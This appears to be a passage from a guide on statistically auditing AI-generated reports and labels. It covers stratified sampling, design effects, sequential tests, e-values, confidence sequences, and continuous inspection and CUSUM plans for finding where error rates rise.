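The other stratum still needs some checks, because the code that accompanies a paper may prove something other than its main result. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For around 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript, for instance, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that it was sharing formal versions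 of "many of the proofs" and would add more, but it never claimed that the code covered every main result.

Three strata would be better than two: manuscripts without code, manuscripts whose code proves something other than the main theorem, and manuscripts whose code proves the main theorem. A reviewer has to read the proofs in the first two groups. In the third, the computer has checked the proof, so the reviewer mainly has to confirm that the code compiles and that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper.

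Checking that a theorem is stated correctly in Lean can be harder than it sounds. Xena gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. A Lean expert would spot this quickly, but some theorem statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions, so the effort needed to check a statement varies greatly.

Likewise, in software, passing tests are a poor reason to put code in the low-risk stratum if no test runs the part that the AI changed. Checking a few items in that stratum can reveal such mislabelling before the reviewer relies on the label.

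### When the strata are wrong

A reviewer who puts more checks in the late part assumes that it has more errors. The table shows the standard error for three reports under three ways of splitting 100 checks. The even report has an error rate of 3.8% throughout. The reversed report has errors in 8% of its first 600 claims and 1% of its last 400, so its overall error rate is 5.2%.

| Report | 60 early, 40 late | 50 early, 50 late | 36 early, 64 late |
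|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1.88 | 1.75 | 1.68 |
| Even | 1.91 | 1.95 | 2.14 |
| Reversed | 2.19 | 2.37 | 2.76 |

With the correct weights, the estimate is right on average in all nine cases. A wrong guess about where the errors are only makes it less precise. In the even report, 100 checks split 36 and 64 are only as precise as 80 random ones. In the reversed report, the standard error is about a quarter higher than that of a simple random sample.

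Proportional allocation is the safe choice, since it is almost never worse than a simple random sample, even if the strata are meaningless. The even split is a good compromise for a reviewer who weakly suspects that the late part has more errors. It achieves about two thirds of Neyman allocation's gain in precision over proportional allocation in the example report, and loses very little precision if the errors are evenly spread. Making 64 late checks would often put too much weight on the late part of a new document, because the evidence for a late rise is mixed.

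Poorly chosen strata are safe only if the reviewer checks some claims in each one. If a stratum gets no checks, the reviewer has to leave it out or assume an error rate for it, which brings back the bias of a front-loaded review. Very small samples are also a problem. If the reviewer checked only five of the first 600 claims in the example report, a single error among them would represent 120 errors and add 12 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

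The danger is greatest when the reviewer uses early results to decide where to check next. A common approach is to check a small pilot sample from each stratum, estimate the standard deviations from it, and use Neyman allocation for the remaining checks. If the reviewer finds no errors in a stratum's pilot sample, its estimated standard deviation is zero, so it gets no more checks. The reviewer then records an error rate of 0% with no apparent uncertainty. But if 8% of the claims in a stratum are wrong, a reviewer who checks ten of them will find no errors 43% of the time.

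*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) avoids this with a small adjustment. After a pilot of m checks, with X correct, it estimates the accuracy as

(X + 1/2) / (m + 1)

instead of X/m. Ten clean checks then give an estimated error rate of 4.5% rather than zero, so the stratum keeps a share of the remaining checks.

Suppose a pilot of ten checks per stratum in the example report finds no errors in the early part and one in the late part. Without the adjustment, all 80 remaining checks would go to the late part. With it, about 38 go to the early part and 42 to the late part, for totals of 48 and 52 including the pilot. If both pilots are clean, which happens about 39% of the time, the remaining checks are split in proportion to how much of each part is left. Ten checks per stratum give little information about error rates this low, so they should shift the allocation only slightly.

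*TS-Neyman* (2026) updates the allocation as results come in and keeps sampling strata whose variability is still uncertain. This suits a large audit run by software, but someone checking 100 claims by hand can probably do just as well with a fixed minimum per stratum.

With 100 checks, it would be reasonable to use three or four strata and make at least ten checks in each. SAS, a statistics package, requires only one unit per stratum when it applies Neyman allocation. One check keeps the stratum in the estimate but provides almost no information about it, and measuring the variation within a stratum takes at least two. If ten checks find no errors, the upper bound on the stratum's error rate is 26%, which is still high enough to be a serious problem.

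### A clean sample from a very large stratum

A reassuring sample can still leave room for thousands of errors if the stratum is large enough. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, used AI to search 1,153,355 papers for those that introduce tests for language models. A simple classifier scored the titles and abstracts and kept roughly the top 15%. A language model then screened those abstracts and read the full text of the papers that passed, which left a final collection of 14,767.

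Wang then checked random samples from the final collection and from three groups of papers that the process had left out. The last column of the table gives the number of papers in each group divided by the number checked.

| Group | Papers | Checked | Eligible | Papers per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier did not keep | 980,323 | 200 | 0 | 4,902 |
| Model unsure from abstract | 25,079 | 100 | 1 | 251 |
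| Model rejected abstract | 131,525 | 50 | 0 | 2,631 |
| Final collection | 14,767 | 100 | 99 | 148 |

None of the 200 papers from the largest group was eligible. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the share of eligible papers there is 3/200, or 1.5%. That share of the group's 980,323 papers is about 14,700, as many as the final collection contains. So the search could have missed half of all eligible papers, even though the sample contained none.

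The true number of missed papers could well be much lower, since the classifier had put these papers in the bottom 85%, but a sample of 200 is too small to show that. If one of the 200 had been eligible, the estimate would have risen from zero to about 4,900 missed papers. To show with 95% confidence that this group contained fewer than a tenth as many eligible papers as the final collection, Wang would have needed to check about 2,000 papers and find none eligible.

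The calculation is also slightly too generous because it treats the 200 papers as a simple random sample. Wang took 40 from each year from 2022 to 2026, although the years probably differ in size. Finding no errors in 40 papers is consistent with an error rate of up to 7.2% for that year. If one year contained a quarter of the group, about 17,700 eligible papers from that year could have been missed. Wang acknowledges that the checks don't prove that omissions were negligible and that an estimate for the whole population would need the sampling weights.

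Wang could have divided the largest group further by classifier score and put more checks just below the cutoff. That would have been a better way to find missed papers, since they are most likely to be there. But it wouldn't have lowered the upper bound for the papers further down unless Wang trusted the classifier's scores, and the sample was meant to test whether those scores could be trusted.

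A check of only the final collection would have found 99 of 100 papers eligible, but it would have missed the eligible papers that the search wrongly left out. The reviewer can sample the excluded papers here because Wang kept a record of every paper. Any AI that sorts a large pile into "relevant" and "irrelevant", such as emails in a lawsuit or job applications, can also wrongly exclude items. The irrelevant pile should be a stratum of its own, and it often needs more checks than the relevant one.

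### Checking whole pages

Checking every claim on a few random pages is often faster than checking the same number of scattered claims, because the reviewer opens each source and reads the context only once for all the claims that depend on it. But neighbouring claims are often wrong together, for instance because the AI misread one table. Once the reviewer has found one wrong figure from that table, checking more figures from it adds little information.

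The *design effect* measures how much this matters. It is the variance of an estimate from the actual sample divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same number of claims. For pages with m claims each, it is approximately

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ (rho) is the *intraclass correlation*, a measure of how similar claims on the same page are. It is about 0 if errors are scattered at random over the pages, and 1 if every page is either entirely right or entirely wrong. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of random checks that would be equally informative.

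Suppose the example report has 100 pages with ten claims each, and the reviewer checks every claim on ten random pages. If the errors are scattered at random within the early and late parts, ρ is only about 0.03. The design effect is then 1.29, so the 100 checks give about as much precision as checking 78 claims chosen at random. Choosing six early pages and four late ones would recover most of the lost precision, because the loss comes from the difference between the two parts.

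Now suppose the 38 errors are in one burst, filling three pages and most of a fourth. The design effect rises to almost 10, so checking ten pages is about as informative as checking ten random claims. The reviewer would find no errors 65% of the time, compared with 1.7% for 100 claims drawn individually. Stratifying by position doesn't help much here, because the reviewer doesn't know where the burst is.

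Whether to check whole pages depends on how much time that saves. If it lets the reviewer check 150 claims in the time for 100, the effective sample is about 116 in the first case, which is better than 100 scattered checks, but about 16 in the burst. A reasonable compromise is to pick more pages and check two or three random claims on each, which limits how much a burst shrinks the effective sample and still saves some time on sources.

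Agent records can be even worse. When one error carries forward, as in Serval's running counts, checking a hundred consecutive lines might reveal little more than checking the count once.

The design effect also matters when judging an AI system rather than one document. Checking 20 claims in each of five reports gives 100 checks, but claims in the same report share a subject, a prompt and a set of sources. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the effective sample is about 34. Checking five claims in each of 20 reports would raise the effective sample to about 71.

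Errors can cluster across manuscripts as well as within pages. OpenAI's sign error caused three manuscripts to fail because it invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Retraction Watch, the 722 manuscripts covered 372 problems, or about two per problem. A reviewer who picked 25 problems at random and read every manuscript on each would have read about 50 manuscripts, but might have learned little more about the error rate than from reading 25 unrelated ones.

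## Stopping a check early

Stopping a check early because the results look convincing so far raises the chance of a wrong verdict, unless the stopping rule accounts for this. A reviewer checking 100 claims might want to stop after finding three errors in the first eight, or none in the first 60. Some early stops are harmless, such as rejecting a document once its sample contains more errors than a fixed plan allows.

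### Repeated looks

An ordinary significance test assumes that the reviewer looks at the results once, after a number of checks chosen in advance. Suppose 1% of a report's claims are wrong, which the reviewer would accept. The reviewer rejects the report if, at a 1% error rate, the chance of finding at least as many errors as they did is below 5%. With a single look after 100 checks, the reviewer rejects the report if they find four or more errors, and the chance of a false alarm is 1.8%.

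If the reviewer applies the same test after every check, they will reject after finding one error in the first 5 checks, two in the first 35, or three in the first 82. The chance of a false alarm at some point in the 100 checks is then about 11%.

Looking at the results repeatedly also makes a reviewer more likely to accept a bad report. Suppose the reviewer recalculates the usual 95% upper bound on the error rate after every check and accepts the report as soon as the bound is below 8%. If exactly 8% of the report's claims are wrong, the reviewer will accept it within 100 checks about 11% of the time, not the 5% expected from a 95% bound.

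Medical researchers met this problem when they analysed clinical trials before all the patients had been treated. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes how McPherson explained it to doctors. He showed that ten looks at accumulating data raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20%, and that using a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. Researchers have to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance.

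Technology companies have the same problem with A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), in *Let Them Peek*, recommend a few planned looks at the results and a fixed maximum sample, because product teams at Meta need to decide by a deadline. A reviewer with time for 100 checks is in a similar position and could, for example, plan to look after 50 and 100 checks. But when each check takes 25 minutes, it's useful to be able to stop after any of them.

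### Wald's test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets a reviewer assess the results after every item. The test compares an error rate the reviewer would accept, here 1%, with one they would reject, here 8%. It is set to allow a 5% risk of rejecting a report with a 1% error rate and a 10% risk of accepting one with an 8% error rate.

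The reviewer keeps a score, which starts at zero:

1. A correct claim has probability 0.92 in the bad report and 0.99 in the good one. The logarithm of 0.92/0.99 is −0.073, so each correct claim lowers the score by 0.073.
2. An error has probability 0.08 in the bad report and 0.01 in the good one. The logarithm of 8 is 2.08, so each error raises the score by 2.08.
3. If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25 or below, the reviewer accepts the report.
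4. If it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 or above, the reviewer rejects the report. Otherwise, the reviewer checks another claim.

A score at the upper limit of 2.89 means that the results so far are 18 times as probable at an error rate of 8% as at 1%. Every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 18 times as probable for a bad report as for a good one, so the test must reject bad reports at least 18 times as often as good ones. If it rejects 90% of the bad ones, it can reject at most 5% of the good ones. The same argument, applied to acceptance, gives the lower limit.

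The actual risks differ slightly from the chosen ones because the score usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials*, a US Census Bureau paper, describes Wald's test as approximately meeting requirements on these risks.

With no errors, the score reaches the lower limit after 31 claims, since 31 × 0.073 is just over 2.25. With one error it takes 61. The score could also stay between the limits for a very long time, so a reviewer needs a maximum. By the formula in ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (1991), checking here should stop after 86 claims, and the reviewer should then accept the report if it has no more than two errors. The whole test becomes a short set of rules:

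- Accept after 31 checks with no errors, after 61 with one, or after 86 with two.
- Reject at the second error if it comes within the first 19 checks.
- Reject at the third error whenever it comes.

The smallest fixed plan that keeps both risks within their limits takes 65 checks and allows two errors. The table compares the two plans, assuming independent draws.

| True error rate | Wald's test accepts | Average checks | Fixed plan accepts | Checks |
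|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 40 | 97% | 65 |
| 3.8% | 48% | 43 | 55% | 65 |
| 8% | 10% | 28 | 10% | 65 |

At 25 minutes per claim, stopping early saves about ten hours on a good report. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same risks needs fewer checks on average at either of the two chosen error rates. The proof doesn't cover the rates in between, where the test can take longest. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017), the current standard, warns that checking takes longest near a particular error rate. For this test that rate is 3.4%, close to the example report's overall rate of 3.8%.

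ISO also lists drawbacks. Inspectors misunderstand the rules more easily than those of a fixed plan, and nobody knows beforehand how long the work will take. ISO considers the method suitable only when checking an item is expensive compared with the cost of organising the inspection. That is true of scientific claims that take 25 minutes each to check, but not of simple labels that take five seconds.

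### Why the order of checking matters

Suppose a reviewer applies these rules to the example report from page one. About 73% of the time, the first 31 claims are all correct and the reviewer accepts the report at that point, 570 claims before the error rate rises. Including the cases that take 61 or 86 checks, the reviewer accepts the report about 96% of the time. The reviewer never checks past claim 86.

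If the reviewer instead draws claims at random from the last 400, the chance that the first 31 are all correct is 0.92^31, or about 8% (7% by the exact formula for 400 claims). The test rejects this last part about nine times out of ten, though it nearly always accepts the report when the reviewer checks claims in reading order.

The reviewer who reads in order calculates the score correctly, since thirty-one correct claims give the same score wherever they come from. But the score measures the evidence correctly only if each check has the same chance of finding an error, and in reading order the later checks have a higher chance. Early stopping makes this problem worse. A reviewer who reads until time runs out at least knows that the rest is unchecked, but one who stops early has a formal verdict, with stated risks of 5% and 10%, that seems to cover the whole output.

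ISO's 1991 edition rules this out by requiring inspectors to draw items at random and check them in the order drawn. If they draw several at a time for convenience, the order of checking must not depend on the items' original positions. A reviewer who sorts 100 random claims into reading order breaks this rule, and would still accept the example report after 31 checks about 73% of the time.

BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, the British edition of the current standard, also assumes that errors occur randomly and independently. Errors in AI reports often cluster, but when the check follows a random order, their positions don't matter, just as they don't in a fixed-size random sample.

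But drawing claims at random from the whole report isn't enough to protect someone who relies on the late part. As the table shows, the test accepts a report with a 3.8% error rate about half the time. The test is designed to tell a 1% error rate from an 8% one, and combining the early and late parts gives a rate between the two.

The reviewer should divide the report into parts and give each its own random order and its own test. If the first 600 claims are one part and the last 400 are the other, the reviewer accepts the first part about 95% of the time and rejects the second about 90% of the time. The two tests take 68 checks on average and need no more than 100 nearly 90% of the time. It makes sense to begin with the part whose failure would matter most. The reviewer should also decide beforehand how to treat a part left unfinished when time runs out. The cautious choice is not to accept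 it.

Two tests take more work to organise than one. ISO's current edition says that drawing a representative sample is "far more awkward" with a sequential plan when a lot combines material of different quality. A spreadsheet makes this much easier because the reviewer can list each part's claims in random order before starting, then work down each list.

The reviewer should draw the order of the claims before the first check and then keep to it. Hard claims, such as one whose source is behind a paywall, are probably wrong more often. A reviewer who postpones them in favor of easier ones could reach 31 correct claims before checking those most likely to be errors.

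### Betting against a document

Wald's guarantee depends on the reviewer following the accept and reject rules exactly. But a reviewer may stop because a deadline moved, or continue because a colleague has a free hour. Newer methods control the false-alarm rate no matter why the reviewer stops.

The basic tool is the *e-value*. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) defines it as a test statistic that is never negative and averages at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. An *e-process* is a version that the reviewer updates after every check. It's easiest to understand as the money held by someone betting against the hypothesis.

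Suppose the hypothesis is that no more than 1% of the claims are wrong. The reviewer starts with one imaginary dollar. A correct claim multiplies the money by 0.92/0.99, or about 0.93, and an error multiplies it by 8. If the error rate is exactly 1%, the average result of each bet is

0.99 × (0.92/0.99) + 0.01 × 8 = 0.92 + 0.08 = 1,

so the bet is fair. If the rate is below 1%, the reviewer loses money on average. At 8%, the money grows by almost 50% per check on average, although it shrinks on most checks and jumps on a few.

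For example, if the 4th and 12th checks find errors, the dollar falls to $0.80 after three correct claims and rises to $6.42 with the first error. Seven more correct claims reduce it to $3.84, and the second error raises it to about $31.

If the hypothesis is true, *Ville's inequality* limits the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α to at most α, however long the betting goes on. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is therefore at most 5%. If reviewers each start with $1 and stop on reaching $20, they end with at most $1 on average, because no stopping strategy can make a fair or losing game profitable. If more than one in twenty ended with $20, the average would exceed $1.

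The reviewer can therefore check the money after every claim, stop for any reason, and reject the hypothesis if there is $20 or more at that point. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) compared this kind of test, called "anytime-valid", with an ordinary one in simulated surveys with no real effect. It ran both tests after every tenth respondent, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test's false-alarm rate rose far above 5%, while the anytime-valid test's stayed below 5%.

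Wald's score is the logarithm of this money, so the two methods are closely related. Wald's upper limit corresponds to $18, and the stricter limit of $20 allows the checker to stop at any time. The difference is small here. To reject the report, a second error has to come by the 17th check under the $20 limit and by the 19th under Wald's.

Failing to reach $20 isn't evidence that a report is good. A reviewer who stops after five correct claims has about $0.69 and has learned very little. To accept the report, the reviewer has to win the opposite bet, against the hypothesis that at least 8% of the claims are wrong. Each correct claim multiplies the money by about 1.08, and each error divides it by 8. To limit the risk of accepting a bad report to 10%, the reviewer must reach $10, which takes 32 correct claims in a row, one more than in Wald's test.

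Neither bet works if the reviewer checks claims in reading order. Even if 8% of the whole report is wrong, the opening may contain no errors, and the reviewer would then win the second bet every time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers. In its example, an AI claims that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. A persuasive defence of the schedule doesn't lower that probability, because the AI can't influence which requirement the organiser draws.

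A random sample can have too small a chance of catching a single error. If one of 50 requirements is violated and the organiser picks one at random for each check, with repeats allowed, it takes 149 checks to reduce the risk of missing the violation to 5%, so checking all 50 once would be quicker.

### Audits that look for the worst part

After finding two errors in a cost table, a reviewer may want to check more cost tables instead of keeping to one part of the output. This would invalidate an ordinary statistical test, because the results influence which claims the reviewer checks next. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use e-processes to keep the test valid when claims are chosen this way.

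They set up two opposed hypotheses. The first is that the AI system has no *failure mode*, meaning no sizeable group of cases (at least 5% of the total in their experiments) on which its accuracy is below a chosen threshold. Winning the bet against this hypothesis shows that such a group exists. The second is that the auditor's own strategy will settle on such a group within a set number of checks. Winning the bet against this one shows only that the system passed this particular audit.

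For each check, the auditor picks a group that looks weak and draws a case from it. The draw must be random, but the auditor can choose the group on any suspicion, because if every group meets the threshold, no way of choosing groups can make the bet profitable on average.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from hospital notes. Experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 labels to compare with the AI's. Overall, 88% of the AI's labels matched the experts'. Agreement was 100% on the date of last substance use, 68% on patients' contacts and 58% on whether a patient was high priority. In 11 of the 28 categories, agreement was below the 83% threshold.

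The automated auditor began with 20 random labels, then trained a small model to predict where the AI would be wrong and learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The best betting method spreads its bets across the possible times at which the auditor first finds a weak group, an idea borrowed from change detection. This method detected a failure mode more often, and with fewer labels, than every alternative except an auditor given the weak categories in advance.

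Zhou and colleagues also report reaching conclusions with as few as 20 observations, but that number shouldn't be taken as typical of an audit. The fastest results, with 15 to 25 observations, came from a different experiment, in which the researchers took 448 science questions and made up the AI's accuracy on each topic, setting it much lower for chemistry. The auditor that needed so few observations already knew that chemistry was the weak topic.

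Twenty observations also aren't enough to show that a system is good. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can reliably declare a pass before the auditor has used all the checks set aside for finding a failure, which numbered 40 in their main experiments. Even then, a pass may mean little. Systems with a weak group frequently passed when auditors used fixed sampling plans, because those auditors often failed to find the group. These passes were mathematically correct, since the hypothesis was about the auditor's strategy, but a manager who heard "it passed the audit" would probably misunderstand it.

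A targeted audit can't estimate average accuracy either. In the hospital notes, the auditor drew most heavily from the categories where agreement was lowest, so the agreement rate among the labels it checked would tend to be well below the true 88%. Estimating the overall error rate still requires a separate random sample. The audit also isn't designed to measure the AI's accuracy on the worst group, or even to identify that group.

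### An error range that stays valid

A reviewer who stops early may want to know how many claims could be wrong, as well as whether to accept the document. The error rate found so far is a poor guide to that number. If the reviewer stops at the second error, on the 12th check, the apparent rate is 17%, partly because the check ended on an error.

A *confidence sequence* is a range for the true error rate that the reviewer can recalculate after every check. With 95% probability, the true rate stays inside the range from the first check to the last. An ordinary 95% range has that probability only at one sample size chosen in advance.

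Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, developed versions of these sequences for a finite collection in which nobody checks the same item twice. They suit a document well because they treat its contents as fixed and only the order of checking as random. As long as that order is random, they require no assumptions about how the AI makes errors or where they occur.

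Their method for right-or-wrong items works as follows:

1. Before the first check, the reviewer gives every possible number of wrong claims, D, a starting probability. These can all be equal or can favour the numbers that seem likely.
2. After each check, the reviewer updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.
3. For each D, the reviewer divides the starting probability by the current one. If the result is 20 or more, D is no longer in the range.

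For the true value of D, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. By Ville's inequality, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the method has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true value. Badly wrong starting probabilities make the range wider but don't raise this 5% limit, provided the reviewer fixes them in advance.

In one example, an urn contains 1,000 balls, 650 green and 350 red. After 61 random draws, the ranges for the two colours no longer overlapped, so an observer could stop and conclude that most of the balls were green. It took 260 draws to rule out 550 or fewer green balls. After all 1,000 balls have been drawn, the range shrinks to the exact number.

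Being free to stop at any time widens the range. The table gives upper bounds for a report of 1,000 claims after a run of clean checks. The last column uses starting probabilities that favour low error rates, with an average rate of about 2%.

| Clean checks | One planned look | Any time, all numbers equally likely | Any time, low rates favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.8% | 6.9% | 3.8% |

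Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest equal starting probabilities for someone who has no idea of the answer. A reviewer of an AI report usually has some idea, since an error rate of 50% would be obvious within a few checks. Giving low rates higher starting probabilities then brings the bound much closer to that of a single planned look. A reviewer who is certain to complete all 100 checks is still better off using the ordinary bound.

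Other confidence sequences can also be adapted to a finite document. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes a general method and mentions auditing votes as a use. After each check, the reviewer works out what the hypothesis implies about the remaining claims. If the hypothesis is that 80 of 1,000 claims are wrong and the first 100 checked are all correct, the 80 errors must be among the other 900, so the expected error rate for those claims rises from 8% to 8.9%. Each further correct claim is then stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

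This adjustment matters more for short sections. If we assume 8 of a section's 100 claims are wrong and the first 50 are correct, then 8 of the remaining 50, or 16%, must be wrong.

A reviewer who divides the document needs a separate confidence sequence for each part. With two 95% sequences, the chance that at least one excludes the true rate at some point could be nearly 10%. Raising the limit in the third step from 20 to 40 gives each sequence 97.5% confidence, which keeps the combined risk at or below 5%.

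## Finding where the error rate rises

An accept-or-reject verdict is enough for someone who can send the document back, but someone who has to repair it also wants to find the *change point*, the claim at which the local error rate rises. In the example report, that is claim 601. Checking claims in random order protects the verdict from bias, but the reviewer has to put the results back in the document's original order to find the change point.

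How to search for the rise depends on whether the reviewer can look ahead. A reviewer with a finished report can skip to the middle or the end, but one who follows an agent's work or a stream of labels as it arrives has to notice the rise soon after it happens.

### Dodge's continuous plan

In 1943 Harold Dodge, co-author of the Bell Laboratories sampling tables, published a plan for production lines that don't divide their output into lots. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes it as an alternation between two steps:

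1. Check every item until i in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, chosen without bias. At the first error, go back to step 1.

The reviewer corrects every error found. If each claim has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, a stretch of full checking lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p × (1 − p)^i) claims on average, and a stretch of sampling lasts 1/(f × p). Together these give the share of claims that the reviewer checks in the long run:

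F = f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i).

Only unchecked claims can still be wrong after the check, so the share of claims still wrong is p × (1 − F). The table applies this formula to a plan with i = 50 and f = 1/10.

| Constant error rate | Share checked | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 8% | 88% | 1.0% |

The error rate left after review peaks at 2.2%, when the original error rate is about 4%. At lower rates there are few errors to miss, and at higher rates the reviewer is nearly always checking everything. These figures are long-run averages. In *A Study of the Effect of Length of Production Line*, Mayureesawan (2014) simulated production lines of 200 to 15,000 items and found the formulas accurate at every setting tested once a line had at least 2,000 items. The formulas are therefore only a rough guide for a report of 1,000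 claims.

The plan is inconvenient mainly because a single error sends the reviewer back to full checking. Hryniewicz reports that Dodge and Torrey proposed a more tolerant version in 1951, in which the reviewer returns to full checking only if a second error follows soon after the first. That version reacts too weakly when quality suddenly gets worse, so they proposed another in which the reviewer also checks the next four items after any error. This third version seems the best suited to AI text, where errors often occur close together.

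### When the error rate isn't constant

The 2.2% limit assumes a constant error rate, which a reviewer of a long AI output can't take for granted. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, dropped that assumption and proved that the plan still guarantees a limit, although a different one from Dodge's.

The new limit is easy to derive. Write k for 1/f, so that the reviewer samples one claim in k. Each wrong claim that arrives during sampling has a 1 in k chance of being checked, so on average k − 1 wrong claims slip through before the reviewer catches one. Full checking then lasts for at least i claims, and no errors slip through during it. The worst case packs the errors as tightly as possible. Every claim is wrong while the reviewer is sampling, and every claim is right while the reviewer is checking everything. One round of this takes k + i claims on average and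 lets k − 1 errors through, so the share left wrong is

(k − 1) / (k + i).

With k = 10 and i = 50, this is 9/60, or 15%, about seven times Dodge's limit.

In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (1959), Derman, Johns and Lieberman also derived a limit without assuming a constant rate, for an inspector who checks each item with probability 1/k. Hryniewicz gives the formula above, written with f instead of k, and attributes it to both papers.

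The limit holds only if the reviewer chooses claims unpredictably. A reviewer who checks every tenth claim could keep missing errors that follow a repeating pattern, and would then never return to full checking.

Few outputs will come near 15%, because the errors would have to stop whenever the reviewer looked closely. Hryniewicz compares this worst case to an "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, and finds it much more realistic to assume that a process runs at an acceptable rate and then suddenly jumps to a bad one. The example report follows the second pattern. If the reviewer is sampling when the rise comes, as is likely, they will miss about nine errors before catching one. At an 8% error rate, that takes about 125 claims, so the reviewer notices around claim 725. The figure of nine depends only on sampling one claim in ten, so a steeper rise lets the same number of errors through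 over a shorter stretch.

Nine is an average, and about one time in eight at least 20 errors get through. On the example report, the plan would also take more than 400 checks on average, mostly after the rise, and leave about 14 of the 38 errors in place. So it suits someone who can let the results determine the number of checks, but not someone limited to 100.

Girshick (1948), in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*, credits Wald and Wolfowitz with an even simpler plan for a single document. The reviewer divides the text into runs of k claims and checks one random claim from each run, in order. After finding m errors, the reviewer checks everything that remains. Sampling misses an average of k − 1 errors for each one it catches, and it stops at the mth error caught, so on average no more than m × (k − 1) errors remain. With runs of ten and m = 1, a document of 1,000 claims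 is left with at most nine errors on average, whatever order the errors come in.

The order still affects the workload. In the example report, nearly half of such checks would catch one of the six early errors, and the reviewer would then have to check hundreds of claims, most of them correct. Girshick also points out that a limit on the average can allow very uneven results, which vary most when the stretches come in rising order of error rate.

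The US Census Bureau used a related plan to check clerks who coded records and punched them onto cards, work much like bulk labelling. *A Sequential Inspection Plan for Quality Control* (Girshick, 1954) gives the settings for card punching. Inspectors sampled one card in 50 from operators with good results and one in 20 from the others. If it took fewer than 400 cards to find 16 errors, an error rate above 4%, they checked the next stretch in full. The sampling rate barely changes the long-run limit, but Girshick warns that with a very thin sample "the long run may be very long indeed", and that changes may go unnoticed for some time.

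### A score that can't build up credit

Dodge's original plan treats every error as a warning, although good documents contain errors too. A *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, also takes into account how close together the errors are. It uses the steps of Wald's sequential test for 1% against 8%, so a correct claim lowers the score by 0.073 and an error raises it by 2.08. The difference is that the score never falls below zero:

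new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + step).

When the score reaches a chosen level, here 3, the reviewer treats it as an alarm.

The floor at zero keeps a low early error rate from masking a later rise. Without the floor, the score would average about −31 after the first 600 claims of the example report. Each of the last 400 claims raises the score by only about 0.1 on average, so it would need about 345 of them to reach 3. With the floor, the score is usually at or near zero when the error rate rises.

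If the score is at zero, one error raises it to 2.08. A second error triggers the alarm if at most 15 correct claims come between the two, since 4.16 − 15 × 0.073 is just over 3. After 29 correct claims in a row, the score is back at zero and the first error no longer counts. Three errors also trigger the alarm if at most 44 correct claims come between the first and the last.

*Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data* (Crowder, 2023) uses the same method, on a different scale, to watch for ageing parts in the US nuclear stockpile. In one simulated example, an average of 1% of the first 100 parts and 6% of the next 100 were defective, and two failures within 25 parts triggered an alarm. The alarm came at part 132, 32 parts after the defect rate rose, because part 123 had also failed. An isolated failure at part 62 had not triggered it.

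The reviewer should update the score after every claim instead of waiting for the end of a chapter. Reynolds and Stoumbos showed that a CUSUM on individual items detects a change faster than a CUSUM on groups of items, and substantially faster than the traditional chart of each group's error rate.

### Late alarms and false alarms

With a lower alarm level, you catch a rise sooner but get more false alarms. The table gives the average number of checks before an alarm, starting from a score of zero.

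| Alarm level | What can trigger it from zero | Average checks to a false alarm at 1% | Average checks to an alarm at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One error | 100 | 13 |
| 3 | Two errors with at most 15 correct claims between them | about 750 | about 29 |
| 4 | Two errors with at most 2 between them, or three with at most 30 | about 1,900 | about 40 |

A level of 3 seems reasonable for a report of 1,000 claims. At a level of 2, the reviewer would stop at every error, and a level of 4 would add another ten or so checks at each real rise. For an agent that produces 10,000 labels a day, a level of 3 would cause a dozen or more false alarms daily, so a higher level makes sense if each alarm stops the work.

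The number of parts before an alarm varies widely around the average. For the rule of two failures within 25 parts, Crowder found that half of the false alarms at a 1% defect rate came within about 410 parts, but one in 20 took more than about 1,700. At a 6% defect rate, half of the alarms came within about 30 parts, but one in 20 took more than about 100.

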